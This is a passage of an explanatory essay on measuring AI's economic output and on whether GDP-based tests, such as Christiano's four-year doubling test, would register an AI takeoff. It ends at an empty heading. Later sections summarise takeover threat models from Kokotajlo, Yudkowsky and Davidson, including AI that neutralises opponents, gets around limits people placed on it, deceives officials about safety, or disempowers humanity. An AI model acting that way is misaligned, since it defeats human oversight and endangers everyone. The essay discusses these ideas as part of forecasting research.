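Korinek and McKelvey approach the problem from the other end. Instead of looking for AI in GDP, they estimate how much AI the United States produces, then ask how fast that output is growing. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote the paper as a university professor and think-tank fellow.)

They imagine that all the data centres and AI models are on an island. The island buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services to it. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. They call this "AI GDP" and build it up from the electricity that data centres use:

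1. They combine estimates of electricity use with the power needs of each type of chip, which gives the number of hours that chips are running.
2. They multiply those hours by the price of renting each chip. This puts American spending on AI computing at $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assume that AI companies use half of the computing to train and develop models and half to run them for users, because companies publish almost nothing about the split.
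4. They count the training half as investment, and multiply the other half by 1.5 to allow for the profit and software that AI companies add when they sell it.
5. They subtract electricity and labour.

In billions of dollars, this gives:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
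| Labour | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The total for 2025 is about 0.8% of US GDP, roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines. Most of it is the cost of renting chips, so the estimate would be about the same if the models were useless, as long as AI companies kept paying for the computing.

To calculate real growth in AI services, Korinek and McKelvey build a price index from prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. The price per token (a chunk of text about the length of a word) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality a year later. But models' answers have also become 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that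 a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers, which is a price fall of about 94% a year.

Spending on AI services grew about 2.4-fold in 2025 while their price fell by a factor of about 16, so real output grew nearly 39-fold. The calculation for training combines the growth in computing with an estimate that researchers need about two-thirds less computing each year to train a model of a given quality, which implies that real training output grew about ninefold. Combining services and training, then subtracting electricity and labour, gives estimated real AI GDP growth of 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025.

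Real AI GDP rose more than 700-fold from 2023 to 2025. At 2023 prices, the output of 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy produces in a year. Nobody would have paid that much, because the old price overvalues the extra output, as it did with Wentworth's brass.

### How much growth could GDP be missing?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that all these quality improvements would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if they had passed straight into final output. They don't claim that today's mismeasurement is large enough to change the headline figures much, and they accept Syverson and others' finding that earlier errors in measuring digital technology were modest.

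The published bound is looser than it may seem. AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023, 0.35% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. A Fisher index that combines AI GDP with an unchanged rest of the economy, one year at a time, gives about 2 percentage points of growth for 2024 and 5 for 2025, similar to the bound. But a Fisher index overstates growth when a price collapses from one year to the next, as in the earlier example of a sector that became a thousand times cheaper. If the same growth is spread evenly over each year and AI is weighted by its current share of GDP at every moment, AI adds about 0.8 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025.

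Both calculations also assume that firms turn 39 times as much AI into correspondingly more valuable products. Korinek and McKelvey warn that firms might not, since people use powerful models for simple tasks and use AI where it helps very little. The same doubt applies to training output, since a better recipe for training models adds to final output only when someone uses the resulting model.

### From test scores to economic value

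The price index determines most of the result, so it matters whether models with the same test scores are worth the same to their users. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a price index for AI services using the hedonic method that economists use for computers. It combines more than 4,600 test scores into one capability measure for each model, then uses 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the price of a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026.

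His main estimate is that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, compared with the 94% that Korinek and McKelvey use. An index that follows each model's own price, as BLS does for software, fell by only about 7%. AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this kind of index misses the improvement, just as it did for Intel's chips.

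The 40% and the 94% measure different things. Suppose that in January a $10 model can solve hard problems and a $1 model only easy ones. By December, a new $1 model can solve the hard problems and a new $10 model can solve harder ones still. The lowest price for solving a hard problem has fallen by 90%, and Korinek and McKelvey's index would show that drop. But a customer who always buys the best model still pays $10. How much that customer gained depends on what the extra capability is worth, which a hedonic index estimates from how much more buyers pay for better models. The two studies also cover different years.

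Zhu's estimate is also uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 10% to nearly 60% a year, and his index did not fall between January and July 2026. One method let him check nine of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones on his scale. Newer models did suspiciously well on six of them, which may mean that the questions had leaked into their training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it removed much of the price decline under two of his three ways of handling errors in the scores. Test scores can therefore rank models reliably without showing how much better one is than another, and a price index depends on the size of those differences.

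For users, the price of a finished task matters more than the price of a token, because newer models often use many more tokens on reasoning. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen, but he had token counts from only a single date in mid-2026 and had to assume they were the same in earlier months. In a separate study that he cites, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a given task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

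Hulten's theorem gives a rough idea of how much this disagreement matters for GDP. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, sales of AI services averaged about 0.36% of GDP as they grew between 2024 and 2025. Multiplying that by the fall in the logarithm of the price gives the growth that GDP would miss if statisticians recorded no price fall and users benefited in full:

| Price index | Fall in price per year | Growth missed |
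|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price (Zhu) | 7% | 0.03 points |
| Adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 0.2 points |
| Cheapest model in each tier (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 1.0 point |

The middle figure is too small to notice in quarterly data. The last would be an important finding, since it equals half of recent productivity growth. AI services are also growing fast enough that the same error matters more each year. If their share of GDP doubled, all three figures would double.

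Official price indexes already affect the headline figures. When BEA raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026, the upward revision to investment came mainly from software, mostly because BLS had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The estimate of nominal GDP growth rose by 0.6 points and the estimate of real growth by 0.9, so about a third of the revision to real growth came from lower estimated inflation.

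Official prices for AI's inputs have risen while the price of AI itself has fallen. Prices for computers and related equipment had fallen for decades, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the first estimate for that quarter because data centres were buying up chips. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have also risen, possibly in part because companies have added AI features. If statisticians treat the new versions as equivalent to the old ones, as BLS did with Windows 95, they record the whole increase as inflation.

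### When AI replaces workers

Korinek and McKelvey expect larger errors from AI than from earlier technologies because it may substitute for labour, so people's time would no longer limit the gains. They expect AI prices to fall more slowly once that happens, because AI companies could charge closer to what their customers save in wages. Growth in AI output could then start to appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly.

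In terms of the earlier model, they argue that the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs may rise above one, in which case AI would take a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper. AI's share of GDP grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025 while its price collapsed. This is weak evidence for their view, since computing's share also rose in the late 1990s and then shrank, and much of the recent spending is investors' money going into training. There is little sign so far of AI replacing workers on a large scale, and Carollo and colleagues describe its effects on the labour market as small and mixed. Labour's share of output fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling for many years before chatbots.

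AI would make GDP less accurate where it sells services directly in competition with people. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to draw up a simple will, and an AI company starts selling equally good wills for $10. A price index that matches like with like tracks each seller's price separately, so it never records the fall from $300 to $10. If every customer switched, recorded spending on wills would fall by 97%, and so would recorded real output, although people would have as many wills as before. The mobile phone caused the same problem, but the fees that AI could replace are a much larger part of the economy than spending on telephone calls. Replacing workers within a company wouldn't necessarily cause such errors. If a car factory replaces half its staff with AI and makes twice as many cars, statisticians count the cars as they always have.

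### The 2025 System of National Accounts

BEA and other statistical agencies broadly follow an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The 2025 edition classifies AI as a type of computer software and encourages agencies to show it separately. This would make AI easier to see but have little effect on the size of American GDP, which already counts software as investment. The new edition also treats data as an asset that firms produce. This would raise GDP somewhat, because firms' spending on collecting data for their own use would count as investment.

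Statisticians still have to decide how to classify individual AI models. Under the general rules, something is a fixed asset only if firms use it in production for more than a year, and AI companies often replace a model sooner than that. Statisticians also have to divide the cost of training between software and research. Korinek and McKelvey would give "model capital" its own category, but they note that statisticians took decades to count research spending as investment after economists first proposed it.

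The classification does not resolve the problems that Coyle and Poquiz raise, such as households using chatbots for free or a clinic losing fees when patients ask a chatbot instead. It also doesn't supply a price index, which is needed even for software that is never sold. When a bank writes a program for its own use, statisticians value the program at what it cost to write. If AI cuts that cost by two-thirds, recorded investment in the same program falls by two-thirds, unless the price index falls with it.

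## Would a GDP test register an AI takeoff, and how late?

Forecasters define an AI takeoff by changes far larger than any in the GDP figures so far, so none of their tests has yet produced a result. We can still work out in advance whether the tests would give the right answer, and how long it would take.

### The tests

Under Christiano's four-year test, from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any world growth on record.

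He reasoned that companies would be able to build very powerful AI some time before incredibly powerful AI. If the incredibly powerful kind could double output in a year, the weaker kind might raise it by 50% a year. He thought years would separate the two. He used output as the measure because he expected it to rise along with AI's other effects, including military ones.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether a fast takeoff, by this definition, has a precedent. The researchers searched estimates of world output for a doubling in some number of years with no earlier doubling in four times as many years or fewer. They found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, before which output had never doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Another probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when people took up farming. The Industrial Revolution did not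 meet the criterion. The early figures are rough modern reconstructions, mostly from a single data set, so they are weak evidence about what could happen within a decade.

Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, puts this at 20 to 30% growth a year and calls anything above 30% "explosive growth". At 20 to 30%, output doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years, so Cotra's threshold is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

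Her condition about profitable use makes her definition hard to check. If governments banned companies from using such software, it would still be transformative by her definition, even while the world economy kept growing at 3%. We can't tell from published growth figures how fast the economy would have grown without the ban.

### Forecasts

Volunteers have been forecasting the result of the four-year test since 2018 in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles…*, one of several questions about world growth on that forecasting site. In Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?*, people bet play money. The latest forecasts available are:

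| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | 57% | October 2025 |
| World output doubles within some four-year interval before 2050 | 43% | October 2025 |
| World GDP grows at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI | 58% | October 2025 |
| World GDP first exceeds its previous peak by 30% | January 2055 | November 2025 |
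| The same, before 2043 (Manifold) | 45% | July 2025 |
| Highest growth rate in any year this century | 11.3% | June 2026 |
| World growth in 2030 | 4.4% | June 2026 |

Some of these forecasts contradict each other. The question on the four-year test is due to close in 2050, and any four-year doubling before then would also count for the question in the second row, so the 57% should be no higher than the 43%. Forecasters may have assumed that one of the doublings happens when they answered the first question, or may have been thinking of dates after 2050.

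Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* shows a forecast of 11.3%, which is inconsistent with the expectation of a 30% year around 2055. Different people answered the two questions, 52 for one and 114 for the other.

Academic forecasters are much more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that GDP per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But nobody asked them about explosive growth, and they were shown growth rates only since 1900, although world growth has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years. Trammell gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than about ten times today's rate, but his estimate isn't comparable with the survey because he assumes that machines automate everything.

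### What counts as world output

Manifold's rules are more specific than most. The market resolves "yes" if the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or a similarly credible institution reports that, in some year before 2043, world output adjusted for inflation was more than 30% above its previous peak. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a slump doesn't count. But the rules don't say how to add up different countries' output, and the market's creator can reject a source as unreliable. These gaps could also affect a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that uses the same wording.

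The World Bank and the IMF add up countries' output differently. The World Bank converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, using average prices from 2010 to 2019. The IMF's headline figure for world growth weights countries by purchasing power, which gives more weight to poorer countries, where a dollar buys more. The United States makes up about 26% of world output at market exchange rates and about 15% by purchasing power.

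Suppose American output grew by 30% in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would be about 10% at market exchange rates and 7% at purchasing power parity. If the takeoff were confined to the United States, American output would have to grow by 107% in a year for world growth to reach 30% at market exchange rates, and by 183% at purchasing power parity. A national takeoff could therefore be well under way before a test based on world GDP detected it.

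The index formula could make an even bigger difference. In the earlier example of a sector that becomes a thousand times cheaper within a year, the American Fisher formula shows output rising 7.3-fold if the elasticity of substitution is one, although people gain only 41%. The European Laspeyres formula shows a 51-fold rise, because it values all the new output at the old price. A formula that used only the new prices would show a 5% rise. Whether the event counted as a one-year doubling would therefore depend on the formula. This problem arises only if statisticians record the price fall.

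### AI that can do any human work

Whether a four-year doubling comes first depends mainly on how fast AI output grows and how well it replaces human work. The simplest case assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently Christiano himself, worked through what happens if AI output triples every year.

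If human output stays constant at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total grew from 1.012 to 2. That is a 1.98-fold increase, just short of a doubling. If human output instead grows by as little as 0.4% a year, total output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

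More generally, if AI output multiplies by m each year and human output is constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 1/(m − 2) of human output. At tenfold growth, that is an eighth. Total output is then only 12.5% above human output, but it doubles over the next year, from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output.

The next table adds growth of 3% a year in human output:

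| Yearly multiple of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | fast |

In the last row, nearly half of the growth over the previous four years is ordinary human growth. The boundary between slow and fast is at a multiple of about 3.2.

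The figures for AI so far fall on both sides of this boundary. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold in 2025 in current dollars and almost 28-fold after they adjusted for falling prices. Neither figure belongs in the table, because the model measures AI output by how much human work it could replace. Revenue understates this when AI sells for less than the worker it replaces, and test scores don't measure it.

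The commenter puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when Christiano wrote the essay. Nearly all of that probability is on outcomes close to the boundary, with less than 10% on a sudden leap from almost no effect to an overwhelming one. He adds that the verdict may depend on how people value AI research. If AI companies earn tens of trillions of dollars before their systems transform the world, a slow takeoff is very likely. If they earn only tens or hundreds of billions, the verdict depends on whether output includes what investors think the research will eventually be worth. National accountants mostly count research at what it costs.

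In reality, AI and people also make each other more productive, which raises output early and makes a slow takeoff more likely. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 2 instead of infinite, so that total output is (1 + √AI)² when human output is 1. AI output then has to grow about 5.6-fold a year, instead of about 3-fold, for takeoff to be fast. If it grows tenfold a year, total output rises by about 50% before the first one-year doubling begins, instead of 12%. People would also still handle the long tasks that AI can't finish alone, and the commenter thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that this effect is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter expects people to add too little for this to matter.

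If the elasticity is well below one, output runs into the ceiling that weak links impose, possibly before either doubling occurs. In that case, the four-year test never gives an answer. A forecasting site with a deadline would have to cancel the question or resolve it as "no", the same result as for a fast takeoff.

### From a jump in January to a published figure

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 some new AI system raises American output by 10%, and that output stays at the higher level. On the usual schedule, the figures would come out as follows:

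| Date | Publication | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2027 | BEA's first estimate for January to March | Growth at an annual rate of about 46%, plus ordinary growth |
| Late May and late June 2027 | Second and third estimates | The same jump, with fuller data |
| Late September 2027 | Annual update | Revisions to roughly the last five years |
| January 2028 | IMF's first estimate of world growth in 2027 | About 1.5 points of extra world growth |
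| Mid-2028 | World Bank's annual data for 2027 | Country figures from national agencies |
| Around 2033 | Comprehensive update with data from the 2027 economic census | The most detailed figures on what firms sold |

The annual rate is 46% because BEA reports what growth would be if the quarter's increase happened four times in a row. The IMF's update of 19 January 2026, linked in a comment on Manifold, already put world growth in 2025 at 3.3%. The IMF can publish this early because it estimates the months for which countries haven't yet reported.

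BEA's revisions are too small to hide a jump like this. Its first estimate of a quarter's annualised growth changes by an average of about half a percentage point, up or down, by the second estimate, 0.6 points by the third and 1.2 points by the latest figures. If everything is measured correctly, the delay is therefore about four months.

Smaller accelerations take far longer to confirm. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and errors in early estimates have one of 1.5 points. The combined standard deviation is about 2.5 points, so average growth over n quarters has a standard error of 2.5/√n. For a one-point rise in growth to be twice the standard error, n has to be 25, which is more than six years of data. A five-point rise would meet that threshold in a single quarter. Economists took about three years to recognise the acceleration of 1995, which is less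 time than this rule implies.

Tests based on world GDP use calendar years, which adds another delay. Suppose that world output is flat through 2026 and then begins to double every year on 1 January 2027. Average output in 2027 would be only 44% higher than in 2026, because most of the growth comes late in the year. Average output would first double from one calendar year to the next in 2028, and the IMF would report this in January 2029, when output would already be four times its original level. If growth instead rose to 30% a year, measured growth for 2027 would be about 14%.

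Measured annual growth also depends on when in the year a jump happens. If world output rose by 30% overnight on 1 January and then stayed flat, annual growth would be the full 30%. If it did so on 1 July, growth would be 15% that year and 13% the next. Manifold's market would count the January jump only if it were very slightly larger than 30%, and would never count the July jump.

These delays matter most when AI output grows fast. If it triples each year, world output starts growing at 30% a year about 20 months before the first one-year doubling begins. If it grows tenfold each year, the gap is about seven months, so the doubling begins before anyone has a full year of 30% growth to report. In that case, the doubling begins about 13 months after AI output reaches 1% of human output, and the IMF would publish one or perhaps two January estimates in that time.

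All of this assumes that statisticians price the new products properly from the start, and not years late, as they did with mobile phones.

### Ireland in 2015

GDP can also jump without any technological change. In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that real GDP had grown by 26% in 2015, up from its March estimate of 7.8%. Later revisions have left the figure at about 25%, which is well within Cotra's range for transformative AI. Employment grew by only two or three percent in 2015.

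Multinational companies had moved the ownership of patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, and leasing companies had added aircraft to their Irish books. Suppose an Irish subsidiary acquires the rights to a phone, pays a Chinese factory $200 to make each one, and sells it in Germany for $600. The accounting rules treat the phone as an Irish export and the factory's fee as an Irish import, so Irish GDP rises by $400 for each phone, even though the phone was designed elsewhere and never enters Ireland.

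The Irish statisticians were following international rules, but the economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". In 2017 Ireland's statistics office began publishing a modified measure of national income that leaves out most of these effects. For 2016, this measure was about a third lower than GDP.

Ownership of AI models is just as easy to move. If a company shifted models that earn $60 billion a year to a country with a GDP of $300 billion, that country could record 20% growth without any new activity there. World GDP would be distorted less. Ireland produced about 0.4% of world output, so its jump could add at most 0.1 percentage points to world growth, and lower recorded output in other countries should offset some of that.

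### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that GDP growth could be the wrong thing to watch even if everyone knew the figure instantly. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, focuses on what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen on the day someone deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier.

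Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both result from progress in AI. Each would require certain capabilities and follow them after some delay. The two would arrive together only if they required similar capabilities and had similar delays, and Kokotajlo sees little reason to expect that.

He thinks the point of no return is likely to come before AI speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI that advised a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth using. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many good products take to win a market. Rather than take power, an AI might only need to persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, when many respected people already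 believed it had. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the economy.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect and takes seriously an objection to it from Christiano. Some readers also disputed his reading of the growth figures. Replying to one of them, he translates the history into modern terms as American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven. He says an observer would first suspect a new era of growth at the end of the seven-year doubling.

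Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, and many groups have advanced AI, and how strange the world has become. He describes two scenarios in which this definition and the four-year test disagree.

In one scenario, companies need several years to put new technology to use around the world. Weaker AI systems are profitable, people see several alarming failures, and everyone is worried by the time a truly dangerous system appears. That system needs much less time to neutralise its opponents than the earlier inventions need to spread through the economy. When those inventions finally raise output, research has already advanced much further, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the four-year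 test, although people had years of warning.

In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's big computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to replace many workers, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly. The economy speeds up later and gradually, as costs fall and the AI gets around the limits people placed on it. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test, although the decisive event came with little warning.

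These scenarios are good evidence that growth and danger are only loosely linked, but weaker evidence that the danger comes first. Kokotajlo lists many ways this could happen, but a similar list for the opposite order would be easy to write, and he accepts that such cases are plausible. In a later review of his own post, he reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation and raise output before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but didn't change his mind.

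Forecasters expect a delay between capable AI and fast growth. The median forecast on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed…* (2020) and its linked questions is that world GDP will first rise 25% above its previous peak 3.4 years after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) arrives. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after. The forecasts don't cover the point of no return.

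### Regulation and sudden catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects GDP to show nothing before AI kills everyone. In a written debate about the four-year test and what might come before a catastrophe (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

One of his reasons is regulation. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Governments could greatly raise output now by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they don't. He expects them to block AI in the same way until some AI is powerful enough to get around them. He suggests that the company that ends the world might also be able to build a true self-driving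 car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that some processes change abruptly at a threshold. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it keeps growing. He thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. A slightly weaker system might then exist only a month or an hour earlier, and would have almost no effect on the economy.

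Christiano replied that an earlier system would already have crossed any such threshold, because if some AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, a system built years before could have done so in a month. He also thought that if a world-ending AI could appear from nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky answered that regulation holds back products but would not hold back an AI that ignored the law.

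On regulation, Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build the things AI could help people make in large quantities, such as factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. He also thought that adoption by a few large firms would be enough. He said Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he could imagine it and its peers reaching 10 to 20%. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

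The earlier weak-link formulas give a rough estimate of how much regulation could limit output. Housing, health care and education take about 37% of American consumer spending. Suppose governments kept AI out of all three while it made everything else free, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Output would rise by about 53% if no displaced workers moved into those three sectors, and about fourfold if all of them did. Such regulation could therefore delay a doubling of output while workers moved, but probably couldn't prevent it permanently. Yudkowsky's case also requires governments to restrict much of the rest of the economy, or AI to remain too weak to transform it.

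Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe. He thought this very likely, although it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He accepted that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended. They did not settle the terms.

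The boom in data centres since then fits Christiano's expectation of rapidly rising investment in AI, but it does little to settle the argument. Yudkowsky allowed that people might spend a trillion dollars on AI research and the fatal system might still come from an unusual project outside the mainstream. Faster growth outside the AI industry would be better evidence for Christiano, and the figures up to 2026 don't clearly show any.

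*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short post on the same dispute, builds on Yudkowsky's point about regulation. It notes that rules against AI in housing or medicine probably wouldn't stop researchers from using AI for safety work, so very capable AI tools could matter a great deal for safety while GDP stayed on trend.

### Which takeoffs would register?

Sorting these cases by what the official figures would show, and when, gives four groups:

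| Result | Case | What the figures would show |
|---|---|---|
| Registered promptly | A correctly priced jump across much of the American economy | Visible after about four months |
| Registered promptly | AI replaces all kinds of work and its output triples yearly | More than a year of exceptional growth before output first doubles in a year |
| Registered late | AI output grows tenfold a year | The doubling begins before anyone can report a full year of 30% growth |
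| Registered late | Agencies are slow to add AI services to price indexes | Some growth appears years later, after revisions, or is lost |
| Registered late | Firms take years to adopt AI | Accurate figures, but possibly after the point of no return |
| Never registered | AI and human work are strong complements | Growth never reaches the threshold |
| Never registered | Governments keep AI out of most industries | Growth stays on trend despite very capable AI |
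| Never registered | A catastrophe comes before AI has spread | Nobody is left to publish the figure |
| Falsely registered | Companies move intellectual property to a small country | A national jump, as in Ireland |
| Falsely registered | The economy recovers from a deep slump | Fast growth, unless the test compares output with its previous peak |
| Falsely registered | A price collapses within a year and the index uses old prices | A doubling when people are only moderately better off |

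## What would register a sudden jump sooner than GDP?

GDP registers most of AI's effects only after firms have put it to use. An earlier signal has to come from something that changes before then, such as what AI systems can do, how many chips are running or what investors expect. Forecasters and economists have proposed measures of all three.

### What AI could do

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) defines takeoff by what AI can do instead of by economic output. It is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, performing them as well as a human professional, to when it could do so for 100% of them. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2022. The definition doesn't require firms to have automated the tasks, so a ban on AI in hospitals wouldn't slow a takeoff in this sense.

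Suppose AI suddenly became able to do all legal work, and legal work made up 2% of the value of cognitive tasks. Davidson's measure would rise by two percentage points, so a jump in one sector would look small, as it does in GDP. But the measure would rise straight away, and law would keep its 2% weight however cheap legal advice became. A jump across all office work would appear at full size. The measure would never include kinds of work that did not exist in 2022.

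These are Davidson's probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Whole economy | Whole economy, if such AI is much easier to train | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

He calls these numbers "not robust" because they depend heavily on how much harder the 100% system is to build than the 20% one. His best guess is that it needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, that would take nearly six years, and if it grew a hundredfold a year, two years. He thinks growth will probably be above the lower rate and could reach the higher one, partly because AI will do some of the research.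 In his simulations, this shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The last column shows longer takeoffs because he expects AI to reach 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of tasks in general, so takeoff is measured from an earlier date.

Davidson expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. If AI does what people want, he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because displaced workers will resist and people will be cautious about handing over decisions. He gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when some system first becomes able to disempower humanity. A measure of capability could therefore give years more warning than GDP.

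Nobody publishes this percentage. To measure it, someone would have to list the tasks in the economy, value them, and test AI on a fair sample, and tests are a poor guide to what AI can do in a real workplace. Reaching 20% also might not mean that full automation is close. Davidson points out that machines may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating everything.

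### Chips, electricity and revenue

Chips and electricity are easier to count than tasks. Korinek and McKelvey, who estimated the size of the American AI sector, also give figures for the computing behind it:

| American AI | 2023 | 2025 | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of electricity | $2.3 billion | $11.9 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Spending on computing | $37 billion | $219 billion | 2.4-fold |
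| Computing done, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 10.7 million | 3.1-fold |
| Quality-adjusted output | – | – | 24-fold |

Computing grew faster than electricity costs because newer chips do more work with the same power. The much larger figure in the last row comes mainly from better algorithms, and it depends on the disputed price index for AI. If a new algorithm overnight tripled what existing chips could do, only the last row would change, because the same chips would be drawing the same power.

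Electricity use is measured in physical units, so it needs no price index. At about 8.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American industry, $11.9 billion buys around 140 terawatt-hours, roughly 3% of the country's electricity. But power stations and data centres take years to build, so AI's electricity use can't jump tenfold in a month even if its abilities do.

American agencies publish electricity sales every month, but they put most data centres in the same category as offices and shops, so the figures don't show data centres' use separately. Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of that use, then check the result against chip sales, which manufacturers report quarterly. The chip-sales method covers the whole world and shows spending up 166% in 2025, compared with 142% in the United States.

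A boom in AI would raise computing and electricity use well before it changed total output. A breakthrough in batteries or farming would leave these two measures almost unchanged. If AI transformed the whole economy, they would show how much computing was available but not what people had gained from it.

Revenue comes closer to that, because customers pay only for AI they think is worth the price. Listed companies report it every quarter. Private ones occasionally announce a "run rate", usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which could reflect a surge in demand within weeks. Few companies publish enough detail to calculate a total, so Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $164 billion for AI services in 2025 is an estimate based on computing costs.

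Adding up company revenues would count some money several times, as with the laptop's silicon, because app makers pay AI companies, which pay cloud companies. Revenue also leaves out free use, and it can stay flat while falling prices let customers do far more. It could also miss a takeoff inside a leading AI company, which Davidson thinks might keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them.

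### Industry-level productivity

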